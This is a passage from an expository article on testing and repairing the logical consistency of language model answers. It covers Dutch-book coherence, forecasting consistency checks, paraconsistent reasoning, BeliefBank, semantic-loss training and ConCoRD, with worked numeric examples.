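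A tester can avoid the problem of rounding by checking the confidences themselves. A set of confidences is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible combinations of true and false produces all of them. Suppose that a model gives A a probability of 0.6, B a probability of 0.7, and "A and B" a probability of 0.2. These three numbers fix the probability of every combination:

| Combination | Probability |
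|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.2 |
| only A true | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| only B true | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| neither true | 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 |

No probability can be negative, so the model's confidences are incoherent. The probability of "A and B" must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, which here is 0.3.

For larger sets, the tester can use linear programming, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities of the combinations, which must be at least zero and add up to 1. For each statement, the probabilities of the combinations in which it is true must add up to the model's confidence in it. The solver either finds such a distribution or proves that none exists. This simple version lists every combination, so it still works only for small sets. In general, this difficulty can't easily be avoided, because satisfiability is a special case of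 the problem. If every confidence is 1, the confidences are coherent only if the answers are satisfiable.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to argue that confidences should obey these rules. Suppose a person will pay up to $0.51 for a bet that pays $1 if a statement is true, and the same for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, someone who buys both bets pays $1.02 and is certain to get back $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes the mathematical core of the argument as a theorem, that incoherent confidences always allow a Dutch book, and its converse, that coherent ones never do.

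In the example with A and B, a bettor sells the model a $1 bet on A for $0.60 and a $1 bet on B for $0.70, then buys a $1 bet on "A and B" from it for $0.20, which leaves the bettor with $1.10. If both statements are true, the bettor pays out $2 and gets $1 back. If only one is true, the bettor pays out $1, and if neither is true, nothing. The bettor therefore makes at least $0.10. This guaranteed profit shows that the model's probabilities conflict, even though a language model has no money to lose.

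The distance to the nearest coherent set plays the same role for confidences as the repair distance does for yes/no answers. If we add up the changes to each number, the distance in this example is 0.1, which we can reach, for example, by raising "A and B" to 0.3 or by lowering A to 0.5. If we use straight-line distance instead, the nearest coherent set is unique. The confidences in A and in B each fall by 0.033, the confidence in "A and B" rises by 0.033, and the distance is about 0.058. A tester who reports this distance should say how they measured it.

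For the swallow with hard rules, the coherent confidences that require the least total change are 0.7 for "bird" (down from 0.9) and 0.3 for "fish" (down from 0.6). "Gills" stays at 0.3 and "wings" at 0.95, so the distance is 0.5. Converting the new confidences to yes or no gives the same answers as the MaxSAT repair.

### Betting against forecasters

Checking for coherence is especially useful with forecasts, because nobody can score their accuracy until the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and scored how inconsistent the probabilities were (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024).

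Their main measure, the arbitrage metric, is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. The trades follow a logarithmic rule, in which moving the price of a true statement from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is:

profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation give a guaranteed profit of about 0.01, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give about 0.0001. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give about 0.057, because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. The guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, measured as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences for the separate statements.

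Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. The example with A, B and "A and B" gives about 0.008, so it would pass even though the forecasts are incoherent. They set the threshold above zero because models vary slightly from run to run, and a forecaster who says 48% once and 50% the next time can still be useful.

They also use a frequentist metric, based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. This forecaster's numbers would be slightly off by chance. The metric measures how many standard deviations the model's forecasts are from what the forecaster would report on average.

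The team collected 242 usable questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used 1,000 of the questions they generated from news articles. All were about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then wrote related questions, such as the negation of a question or the combination of two. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 groups of related questions, 500 for each of ten checks. The table shows four of the checks, with failure rates for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, under the arbitrage metric. It also shows the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency and the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. The first number in each cell is for the questions from forecasting sites, and the second is for those from news articles.

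| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

The failure rates partly reflect the form of the rules. A model can pass the "and" rule more easily than the negation rule because "and" allows a range of answers, while negation requires an exact sum.

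Over all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.62 and 0.49 with the arbitrage metric, and 0.85 and 0.66 with the frequentist one. Better models tend to do better on both, which explains part of the correlation. For comparison, the correlation between forecasting error and the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.55 and 0.38. So the arbitrage metric predicted forecasting skill only slightly better than MMLU did, and the frequentist metric predicted it clearly better. The set of forecasters was small, and the team excluded those that did worse than always guessing 50%.

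Always guessing 50% satisfies seven of the ten checks, including negation, consequence and "and". It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 but the forecast for "A and B" is 0.5, and it also fails a three-event version of that check. Under the arbitrage metric, these two checks had the strongest correlations with forecasting error on both sets of questions, probably because a cautious forecaster can't pass them just by staying near 50%.

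Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them coherent. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model related questions and replaces its forecast with the one that a bettor's trades would produce. With GPT-4o-mini, this made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the system used, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. The system also doesn't guarantee consistency on its own check. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for three successive paraphrases of a question, the system changes the first two to about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

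These results are for models from 2024, and the team warned that they might not hold for later ones. The team also released 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Testers can already use these checks to measure a newer model's consistency, but they can't tell how well that consistency predicts accuracy until the questions resolve.

### Leaving contradictions in place

In ordinary logic, a single contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a swallow is a fish and also isn't. From "a swallow is a fish", it follows that either a swallow is a fish or the moon is made of cheese. Since a swallow isn't a fish, the moon is made of cheese. A program that reasons from a language model's answers therefore has to remove every contradiction or use a paraconsistent logic, in which this argument fails.

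Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. Their system asks a model separately whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it. The table shows how often each of the four possible results occurred for three large models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on proposed answers to questions from GPQA, a difficult science test.

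| Verified? | Refuted? | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 21% |
| no | yes | false | 38% |
| yes | yes | contradiction (a "glut") | 30% |
| no | no | no verdict (a "gap") | 11% |

When the system withheld judgment on gluts and gaps, it answered 59% of the questions, with a macro F1 (a score that averages performance on correct and incorrect answers) of 0.70. The same models scored 0.63 on all the questions when asked for a plain true or false. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because any method that skips hard questions should score better on the rest. The two-question method also took about twice as much time and computation.

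Some gluts may come from the wording of the prompts. In one version of the prompts, the verification prompt tells the model that its goal is not to find fault, and the refutation prompt tells it to build a case against the answer. A model that follows both will contradict itself. With these prompts, GPT models produced gluts 59% of the time on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and Claude models did so about 20% of the time.

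Allen and colleagues also built a reasoning program around the method and tested it on a deliberately flawed collection of 28 rules about medicines, some of them false, and 200 facts about particular drugs. The program chained the rules to derive 712 further statements and checked them with GPT-4o, whose answers conflicted with the collection in 92 cases. For example, a false rule implied that all 25 opioids in the collection were non-addictive, and GPT-4o refuted each conclusion. The program could still use the rest of the collection because, in a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement.

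The program reported that the whole collection was satisfiable despite the 92 conflicts. It stores "verified" and "refuted" as separate facts, so a statement can be both (a glut) without making the set unsatisfiable. Satisfiability is therefore a much weaker test in this logic than in ordinary logic, and the number of gluts is the more useful measure. That number has the same weakness as a violation count, since removing the one false rule about opioids would remove 25 gluts.

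Allen and colleagues describe gluts as "not errors requiring repair", because they reflect real inconsistency in what the model has learned. In the medicine example, though, the gluts are useful mainly because they lead a person to the false rules, which someone should then fix. The paper leaves for future work a direct comparison with ordinary reasoning programs that repair contradictions.

Their logic doesn't fully resolve the preface paradox either. It still allows a program to join verified statements with "and", so from ten independent verified statements, each 90% likely to be true, the program can derive a verified claim that all ten are true, which is only 35% likely. If the model also verifies the preface, the program records a glut and continues. Some other paraconsistent logics block the joining step, so someone can accept A and accept B without being committed to "A and B". These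 logics fit the preface better, but they also block many ordinary arguments that need two premises, such as inferring "Rex is a dog" from "Rex is a poodle" and "all poodles are dogs".

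## What did BeliefBank find when it repaired a model's answers?

Some inconsistent sets of answers are reasonable, but a model that calls a pine both a plant and a vertebrate has made a mistake. In 2021, Kassner and colleagues tested whether removing such contradictions would also make a model's answers more accurate. Accuracy improved by a wide margin, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because the rules they used for repair overlap with the labels and the score.

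### The rules and the facts

The team began with 121 general concepts that appear often in ConceptNet, such as "mammal", and left out ambiguous words such as "bat". For each concept, they collected ConceptNet's entries under six relations, including what the thing is, what it has and what it can do. They turned the entries into implications and discarded the false ones by hand, which left 1,836.

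The other 776 rules, the mutual exclusions, came from the category trees in ConceptNet and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The team assumed that nothing belongs to two categories directly under the same parent, as fish and birds might be. They call this an approximation. It would fail for "pet" and "reptile", for example, if both sat directly under "animal".

The team produced the 12,525 labeled facts, about 147 for each animal or plant, partly by hand and partly by applying the rules. For each animal or plant, they labeled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied, then used the rules to infer the rest. For example, "a poodle is a dog" would yield "a poodle has a tail" and "a poodle is not a bird". The team called the labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions, so some inferred labels may be wrong.

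The model was the large version of Macaw, which has 770 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on about 400,000 questions with answers, and Kassner and colleagues did not train it further.

### Two ways to change the answers

The questions came in ten equal batches, and the system stored every answer. After each batch, a MaxSAT solver ran over all the answers so far, using the clauses and weights described earlier. It could change answers from earlier batches as well as new ones.

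The other mechanism, feedback, adds stored answers to the prompt when the system asks a new question. For example, Macaw answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but no when the sentence "Swallows are not fish" came before the question.

The simpler version of feedback picks three random stored answers about the animal or plant in the question. The other version uses the rules to pick relevant ones. Suppose the new question is whether a poodle is an animal. The program assumes that the answer is no and looks for stored answers that would then break a rule, such as "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal". It then does the same for the answer yes. It puts the three answers with the strongest clashes into the prompt. If there are no clashes, it uses a random answer about poodles.

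In an earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory*, the system used feedback to ask old questions again. The final version uses feedback only for new questions, so only the solver can change a stored answer.

### Accuracy and consistency after ten batches

Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true statements to which it says yes):

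F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

BeliefBank uses F1 because most of the statements are false, so a model could get most answers right by always answering no. The table shows the scores after the last batch, in percent.

| Method | F1 | Consistency (1 − τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random feedback on the same topic | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
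| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. A tester who tracked only consistency would have missed this gain in accuracy.

One reason this can happen is that correcting an answer can break a rule. Suppose a model wrongly says that a swallow is a fish and that it has gills. These answers are consistent with the rule that fish have gills. If a reminder leads the model to correct only the answer about gills, it makes one fewer mistake but now breaks the rule. Other corrections remove violations, and with random feedback the two effects may have roughly canceled out.

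Choosing the reminders by relevance raised F1 by only 1.7 points but consistency by 8.7. The program selects as reminders the answers that a new answer is most likely to contradict, which encourages the model to agree with them whether or not they are correct.

Consistency and F1 also changed differently over time. After the first batch, the solver had raised consistency from 73.2% to 98.2%, but F1 only from 69.2% to 72.3%. By the last batch, consistency had fallen slightly to 96.0%, while F1 had risen to 85.8%. If the batches were spread evenly, the solver had only about 15 answers per animal or plant at first. With so few answers, it can remove almost every conflict but has little evidence about which side is wrong until more answers arrive.

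Combining feedback with the solver gave the best results throughout, but its advantage over the solver alone shrank from 3.8 points of F1 after four batches to 0.8 after ten. With only 85 animals and plants, a difference of 0.8 could easily be noise.

Three smaller tests help explain where the gains came from:

- With random reminders about other animals and plants, F1 was about 72% and consistency about 74%. Kassner and colleagues regard this as no different from the raw model. Taken at face value, though, it is almost a third of the gain from random reminders on the same topic.
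- The team also collected raw answers to every question first and then asked every question again with relevant feedback. F1 reached only 74.5%, compared with 79.5% when the answers built up batch by batch. Although the prompts could draw on more answers, those answers were less accurate.
- In a brief trial with the solver, a person corrected every wrong answer after the first batch, six on average. The final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

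### Why repair raised accuracy

Macaw's mistakes were mostly yes answers to false statements, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". Its recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%.

According to later work on the same data, about 10% of the statements were true. At that rate, in a batch of 1,000 statements, Macaw would accept 98 of the 100 true ones and about 83 of the 900 false ones. If the solver left all the correct yes answers unchanged, an F1 of 85.8% would mean that only about 30 of the 83 false statements were still accepted.

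Macaw's 72.5% consistency was much better than chance, though only slightly above the 70% of a model that always says yes. Macaw gave 181 yes answers in 1,000, or about 18%. By the same calculation, a model that said yes at random at that rate would be about 37% consistent.

Mutual exclusions are good at catching false yes answers because a model breaks one only by saying yes to both categories. Macaw accepted nearly every true statement, so when it accepted a false category, it had usually also accepted the true one that excluded it. If Macaw had mostly given false no answers instead, exclusions would have caught none of them. For example, a model that denies that a poodle is a dog and accepts no other category breaks no exclusion. Only implications could reveal such mistakes, so the same solver might have helped much less.

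The pine is an example of a good repair. Macaw answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each answer has confidence 0.9, every rule has weight 1.0, and λ is 1. The rules are that trees are plants and that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, the second of which counts as two rules.

| Answers changed | Price of the changes | Weight of broken rules | Total |
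|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| vertebrate | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| plant | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| plant and tree | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The solver correctly changes "vertebrate". Without the answer about trees, changing either "plant" or "vertebrate" would total 0.9, and the solver would have no basis for choosing. The answer about trees supports "plant" because "tree" depends on it.

The same mechanism can produce mistakes. Macaw correctly said that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed the answer to say that it is. Macaw had also said that rats catch mice and have tails, and many weak backward rules lead from such features to being a cat. A rule from "has a tail" to "is a dog or a cat or..." has no correct option for a rat unless the list includes a category that rats belong to, such as rodents.

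Suppose each weak rule has a weight of 0.3. Changing the answer to "a rat is a cat" adds a total penalty of 1.9, with 0.9 for the changed answer and 1.0 for the conflict with "a rat is not a feline". Six weak rules in favor of the change add up to 1.8, so the solver keeps the correct answer, but seven add up to 2.1, so it changes it.

Adding the weights treats each rule as independent evidence. But an animal with a tail is also likely to have fur and four legs, so these features together are much weaker evidence for a cat than the same number of unrelated clues. Adding more rules can therefore make the repairs worse, even if every rule is reasonable.

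Feedback also spreads mistakes, and the order of the questions affects which mistakes spread. Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal. When the prompt for a later question included that answer, Macaw also answered that a poodle is not a dog. It had answered the later question correctly when the prompt did not include the earlier answer.

### How the rules affect the scores

The solver minimizes the weight of broken rules, and the consistency score counts mostly the same rules, so the rise to 96% mainly confirms that the solver works. The score stays below 100% because the rules are soft, meaning the solver can break them at a penalty.

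F1 is a better test, but it isn't fully independent either. The team inferred many of the labels from the rules, and the solver changes answers to fit the same rules better. Suppose one rule is that birds can fly, and a person labels "a penguin is a bird" as true. The inferred label for "a penguin can fly" would then also be true. If the solver changed the model's correct "no" to "yes", F1 would rise. A score on the hand-labeled facts alone would avoid this problem.

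Kassner and colleagues also tuned their two rule weights for F1. In their first draft, they had instead tried to measure the strength of each rule directly. Three crowd workers judged whether each rule held always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never, and the team rescaled the average scores to fit the model's confidences. They dropped these ratings from the final version.

The rules also contain knowledge that Macaw may have lacked or failed to use. People had checked that the implications were true, so making the answers fit them would tend to improve accuracy. With false rules, the same solver would have made the answers consistent but less accurate. The experiment therefore supports repairing answers against good rules, but it doesn't show that greater consistency alone improves accuracy.

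### Training on the rules instead

A solver must run each time the system needs consistent answers, and it can guarantee consistency only among the answers in a single run. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari instead trained models to follow BeliefBank's rules, so that no solver is needed afterward (*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, 2025). A workshop paper, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), presented the approach earlier.

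Their training penalty, called the semantic loss, depends on the probability that a rule holds given the model's confidences:

loss = −ln(probability that the rule holds)

Suppose the model gives "a swallow is a fish" a probability of 0.6 and "a swallow has gills" a probability of 0.3. The rule that fish have gills fails only if the swallow is a fish without gills. If the answers are independent, the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the rule holds with probability 0.58 and the loss is about 0.54.

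Training can reduce this loss by making the model less confident that a swallow is a fish or more confident that it has gills. The second change would make the model more consistent but less accurate, so Calanzone and colleagues also include in the loss whether the rule's condition is known to be true or false. A swallow isn't a fish, so the loss becomes −ln(1 − 0.6), or about 0.92, and training can reduce it only by lowering the probability of "fish". For a true condition, such as "a swallow is a bird", the loss is low only if the model accepts both the condition and the conclusion.

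They trained Macaw on facts about seven entities and tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. In the main experiment, they trained it only on facts that were conditions in some rule, so the model had to learn the conclusions through the rules. The table compares this method with ordinary training on labeled answers. The last four rows show results from training on random samples of all the training facts.

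| Training | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| labels, conditions only | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| rules, conditions only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| labels, 10% of facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| rules, 10% of facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| labels, 75% of facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| rules, 75% of facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Training on the rules gave higher scores than ConCoRD, Mitchell and colleagues' solver-based system, which scored 0.91 on both consistency and F1. The model trained on the rules also took about a third less time to run at test. Training on the rules was much better than ordinary training only when the model saw few conclusions. With labels for 75% of the facts, ordinary training did as well on consistency and slightly better on F1.

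Ordinary training on conditions alone made the model answer "no" to almost everything, because about 90% of the facts are false. F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.03, while consistency fell only from 0.83 to 0.72. The consistency scores alone would have shown some decline, but not that the model now missed most true facts.

These scores aren't comparable with those from 2021. Untrained Macaw has an F1 of 81% here and 69.3% in the original paper. Calanzone and colleagues used 2,224 rules, the number left when each mutual exclusion counts once. That could explain part of the difference in consistency, but it can't explain the difference in F1. Comparing each method only with the baseline in the same paper is safer.

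Calanzone and colleagues suggest that their method works so well because the training and test facts are similar. The same general rules apply to the seven training entities and the 85 test entities, so the test shows that the model can apply familiar rules to new animals and plants, but not that it would follow rules it has never seen.

Researchers trained larger models on some kinds of rule and tested them on others. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a model from 2023, had an F1 of 0.27 before training. After training on implications alone, its F1 was 0.98 and its consistency on implications was 0.99. But it then gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time, compared with 66% before. A model could do this if it learned which words belong together, such as "albatross" and "bird", and ignored the word "not".

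Training on implications and negations together worked better overall. For the smaller Llama 2, the average of six scores, one for accuracy and five for consistency, rose from 0.41 to 0.80. The untrained 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.55. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.78. The broader consistency came with lower accuracy, as the smaller Llama 2 had an F1 of 0.75 after the combined training, compared with 0.98 after training on implications alone.

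Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2 for the smaller Llama 2 after the combined training, but didn't change for Llama 3.1. Ordinary training on labels raised the smaller Llama 2's perplexity much more, to 116.9. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the combined training doesn't harm fluency, though the increase for Llama 2 gives some reason to doubt this.

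They also warn that training on wrong rules can damage both consistency and fluency. A tester who finds that an exclusion from ConceptNet is false can delete it and rerun the solver on the original answers, but would probably have to repeat the training to correct a trained model.

### Scores since 2025

Related training work from 2025 has largely moved to other data, such as logical questions about facts in large knowledge graphs. The most recent results that cover BeliefBank come from *LogiConBench* (2026), which introduces a harder test of logical consistency. It reports that the most advanced models it tested, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast from 2025, exceed 95% accuracy on a group of existing datasets that includes BeliefBank. It also rates BeliefBank as the shallowest of these datasets, with only two types of rule and no multi-step reasoning.

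Accuracy above 95% doesn't show how consistent these models are, because consistency is measured as 1 − τ. It may not show much about how well they answer BeliefBank's questions either. If the figure is the plain share of correct answers and only 10% of the statements are true, a model that always says no would score 90%. Macaw's raw answers from 2021 would score about 91%, even though nearly half of its yes answers were wrong. A model with 95% accuracy would still be wrong in a third of its yes answers if all its mistakes were false yes answers. F1 and consistency, the two measures from the original paper, would show more clearly how far models have improved since then.

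## Can the constraints be inferred by another model?

BeliefBank's rules took a lot of manual work and cover only animals and plants. Checking answers about capital cities or photographs would require new rules. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a second model to infer whether one answer entails or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), requires no further training of the model under test, but it does need some labeled questions to set two parameters.

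### How ConCoRD works

1. The model under test proposes one or more answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A small language model turns each question and answer into a statement. "Is a pigeon a living thing?" and "yes" become "A pigeon is a living thing."
3. An NLI model reads the statements two at a time and labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neither. If each statement entails the other, the system treats them as equivalent.
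4. A MaxSAT solver decides which statements to accept.

The solver works on a factor graph and multiplies these terms together:

- A statement to which the model gives probability p contributes p/(1 − p), its odds, if the solver accepts it, and 1 if the solver rejects it.
- A relation that the NLI model labels with confidence q contributes 1 if the combination respects it, and 1 − q if the combination breaks it.

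When a question has several candidate answers, a hard constraint requires the solver to accept exactly one. The best combination is the one with the largest product.

MaxSAT solvers add weights instead of multiplying them, so the system takes logarithms. Accepting an answer then adds ln(p/(1 − p)), the same log-preference that the coherence gap uses. Breaking a relation subtracts −ln(1 − q), which is 2.30 for a confidence q of 0.9 and 4.61 for 0.99.

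### One capital for two countries

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a model whose top answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the candidates are Tbilisi (0.6) and Kabul (0.4) for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi (0.8) and Atlanta (0.2) for Georgia. The NLI model labels the two Tbilisi statements as a contradiction, with confidence 0.9.

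| Afghanistan | Georgia | Odds multiplied | Relation term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 4 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 4 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.5 × 0.25 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.67 × 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 |

The solver correctly changes the first answer to Kabul, but only because the model is more confident about Georgia. If its two confidences in Tbilisi were swapped (0.8 for Afghanistan and 0.6 for Georgia), the solver would keep Tbilisi for Afghanistan and change Georgia's capital to Atlanta.

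Nobody knows in advance how far to trust each of the two models, so ConCoRD has a setting β (beta), between 0 and 1:

score = β × sum of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) over accepted answers + (1 − β) × sum of ln(1 − q) over broken relations

The system keeps the model's own answers when β is 1 and uses only the relations when β is 0. In the Tbilisi example, changing the answer to Kabul lowers the first sum by 0.81 and removes a penalty of 2.30, so the solver makes the change only if β is below about 0.74.

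β does the job that λ did in BeliefBank. Confusingly, ConCoRD also has a λ, which is a cut-off. The system ignores any relation that the NLI model labels with a confidence below λ.

For Macaw-large, the question-answering model from BeliefBank, the best settings were β = 0.753 and λ = 0.855. At that β, the solver would leave Tbilisi as the capital of both countries. A single contradiction with confidence 0.99 could overturn a yes/no answer only if Macaw's confidence in that answer was below about 0.82.

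### When a few denials outweigh many agreements

An entailment holds whenever its condition is false, so the solver can satisfy many entailments at once by rejecting the statement they start from. Suppose a language model says a swallow is a bird, with confidence 0.99, and the NLI model finds ten statements that follow from this, each with confidence 0.9. The language model firmly accepts seven of them and firmly denies three. With both sums weighted equally, keeping "bird" breaks three relations, for a penalty of 6.9, while rejecting it has a penalty of 4.6, so the solver rejects "bird" even though the language model accepts most of its consequences.

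Mitchell and colleagues therefore tried an "entailment correction", which gives a full score only if both statements are true. If the condition is false, the relation contributes √(1 − q), which is half the penalty for breaking it. The printed formula applies the full penalty when both statements are false, but this contradicts the accompanying explanation and is presumably a mistake. Rejecting "bird" now adds ten half-penalties, or 11.5, so the solver keeps "bird". If a statement's consequences have equal confidence, the solver keeps the statement whenever the model accepts at least half of them.

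The correction raised F1 on BeliefBank from 0.909 to 0.914 for Macaw-large and from 0.886 to 0.931 for Macaw-3B. It helped in five of the six model combinations the paper lists and slightly hurt performance in the sixth.

### Inferred rules against hand-made ones

Mitchell and colleagues compared the inferred relations with BeliefBank's hand-made rules, using the same solver for both. Consistency in every row is 1 − τ, measured against the hand-made rules.

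| Model | Constraints | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-large | none (raw answers) | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Macaw-large | hand-made | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Macaw-large | inferred | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-3B | none (raw answers) | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Macaw-3B | hand-made | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Macaw-3B | inferred | 0.931 | 0.947 |

The inferred constraints gave a higher F1 than the hand-made rules for both models. This is odd because the hand-made rules should have had an advantage, since Kassner and colleagues had used them to work out many of the labels. For Macaw-3B, the inferred constraints even did better on consistency, a score that counts violations of the hand-made rules.

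Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly applying rules written beforehand. This is plausible because a rule such as "birds can fly" applies to every bird, whereas the NLI model judges each pair of statements separately and could make an exception for penguins.

Coverage may be another reason. The hand-made exclusions link only neighboring categories, such as birds and fish. An NLI model can also detect that a poodle can't be both a dog and a bathroom, and most of Macaw's mistakes in 2021 were of this sort. For Macaw-large, contradictions alone gave an F1 of 0.892, better than the whole hand-made list, while entailments alone gave 0.827, slightly worse than no repair. But for Macaw-3B, entailments alone did better (0.917) than contradictions alone (0.865), so coverage can't be the full explanation.

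The comparison may also have been uneven, because the paper lists tuned settings only for the version with an NLI model, and a β chosen for one set of constraints may not suit another.

These scores can't be compared with the ones from 2021, when raw Macaw-large had an F1 of only 69.3%. The datasets also differ in size, and Mitchell and colleagues count 12,636 facts and 4,060 constraints, more than the BeliefBank paper gives. The fairer comparison for Macaw-large uses two scores from the 2022 paper, 86.2% with hand-made constraints and 91.4% with inferred ones.

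### Photographs and search questions

ConCoRD also ran on ConVQA, the dataset that groups related questions about the same image, where no list of rules existed. For each of two image models, LXMERT and ViLT, it chose between the model's top two answers. The last column shows the score of a system that always picked the right answer when it was among the two.

| Model | Measure | Raw | ConCoRD | Best possible |
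|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | accuracy | 65.6% | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| LXMERT | perfect consistency | 36.0% | 40.9% | 57.2% |
| ViLT | accuracy | 78.4% | 80.4% | 88.2% |
| ViLT | perfect consistency | 48.9% | 54.8% | 69.0% |

Perfect consistency (every answer in a group right) rises with accuracy. LXMERT's raw scores match what independent errors would produce in groups of about 2.4 questions. At the new accuracy, such groups would have a perfect consistency of about 43%, more than the 40.9% observed, so the extra correct answers account for the whole rise. By the same estimate, they account for about two-thirds of ViLT's rise.

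The paper's examples of failures come from every step. For one image, neither candidate was right. For another, the conversion to statements went wrong, so the NLI model had nothing useful to compare. For a third, the image model gave a wrong answer such high confidence that the solver changed a correct answer to fit it.

Another test checked answers against a sentence that the system had to treat as true. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and each sentence came from a page containing the answer. When asked for Australia's first capital, the base model preferred Canberra, but ConCoRD switched to Melbourne when given a sentence that said Melbourne was the initial capital. The average gain was small. For the largest of the three models, the word overlap between its answer and the right one rose from 0.332 to 0.351. Always picking the best of the model's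 four candidates would have given 0.423.

In all three experiments, ConCoRD made between two and three helpful changes for every harmful one. On BeliefBank with Macaw-3B, 723 changes were helpful and 277 were harmful. This ratio is good enough to raise the average score, but a user who relies on a particular answer may care that more than a quarter of the changes were wrong.

The best β was 0.75 to 0.80 on BeliefBank, 0.21 to 0.40 on ConVQA and about 0.1 on Natural Questions. On ConVQA, Mitchell and colleagues found a good β for almost any λ, but some values of β did not work well with any λ. Of three NLI models, ALBERT was the strongest on Natural Questions and the weakest on BeliefBank. A tester who moves to a new subject therefore still needs labeled questions from that subject, though not a list of rules.

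### Conflicts among three answers

An NLI model that reads two statements at a time can't label a conflict that only arises among three, like the one about Rex the poodle. The ConCoRD paper opens with another example, in which Macaw's answers were that a sparrow is a bird, that a bird has feet, and that a sparrow does not have feet.

The NLI model can still catch the mistake if it has learned that birds have feet, because it can then label "a sparrow is a bird" as entailing "a sparrow has feet". But this doesn't use Macaw's answer about birds in general. If Macaw had said that birds have no feet, its three answers would have been consistent, and ConCoRD would still have found a conflict. Conversely, suppose a model says that a wug is a florp, florps have feet, and a wug has no feet. These answers are inconsistent, but the NLI model has learned nothing about wugs and would probably find no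 conflict.

Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, sketch a remedy in which a model would also rate every group of three related claims, for example on how well the third follows from the other two, and then larger groups as far as is practical. They did not test this, and they warn that the usual ways of turning such ratings into clauses for a MaxSAT solver distort the weights. It would also take a lot of computation, since a set of 150 statements contains about 550,000 groups of three.

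### The cost of comparing every pair

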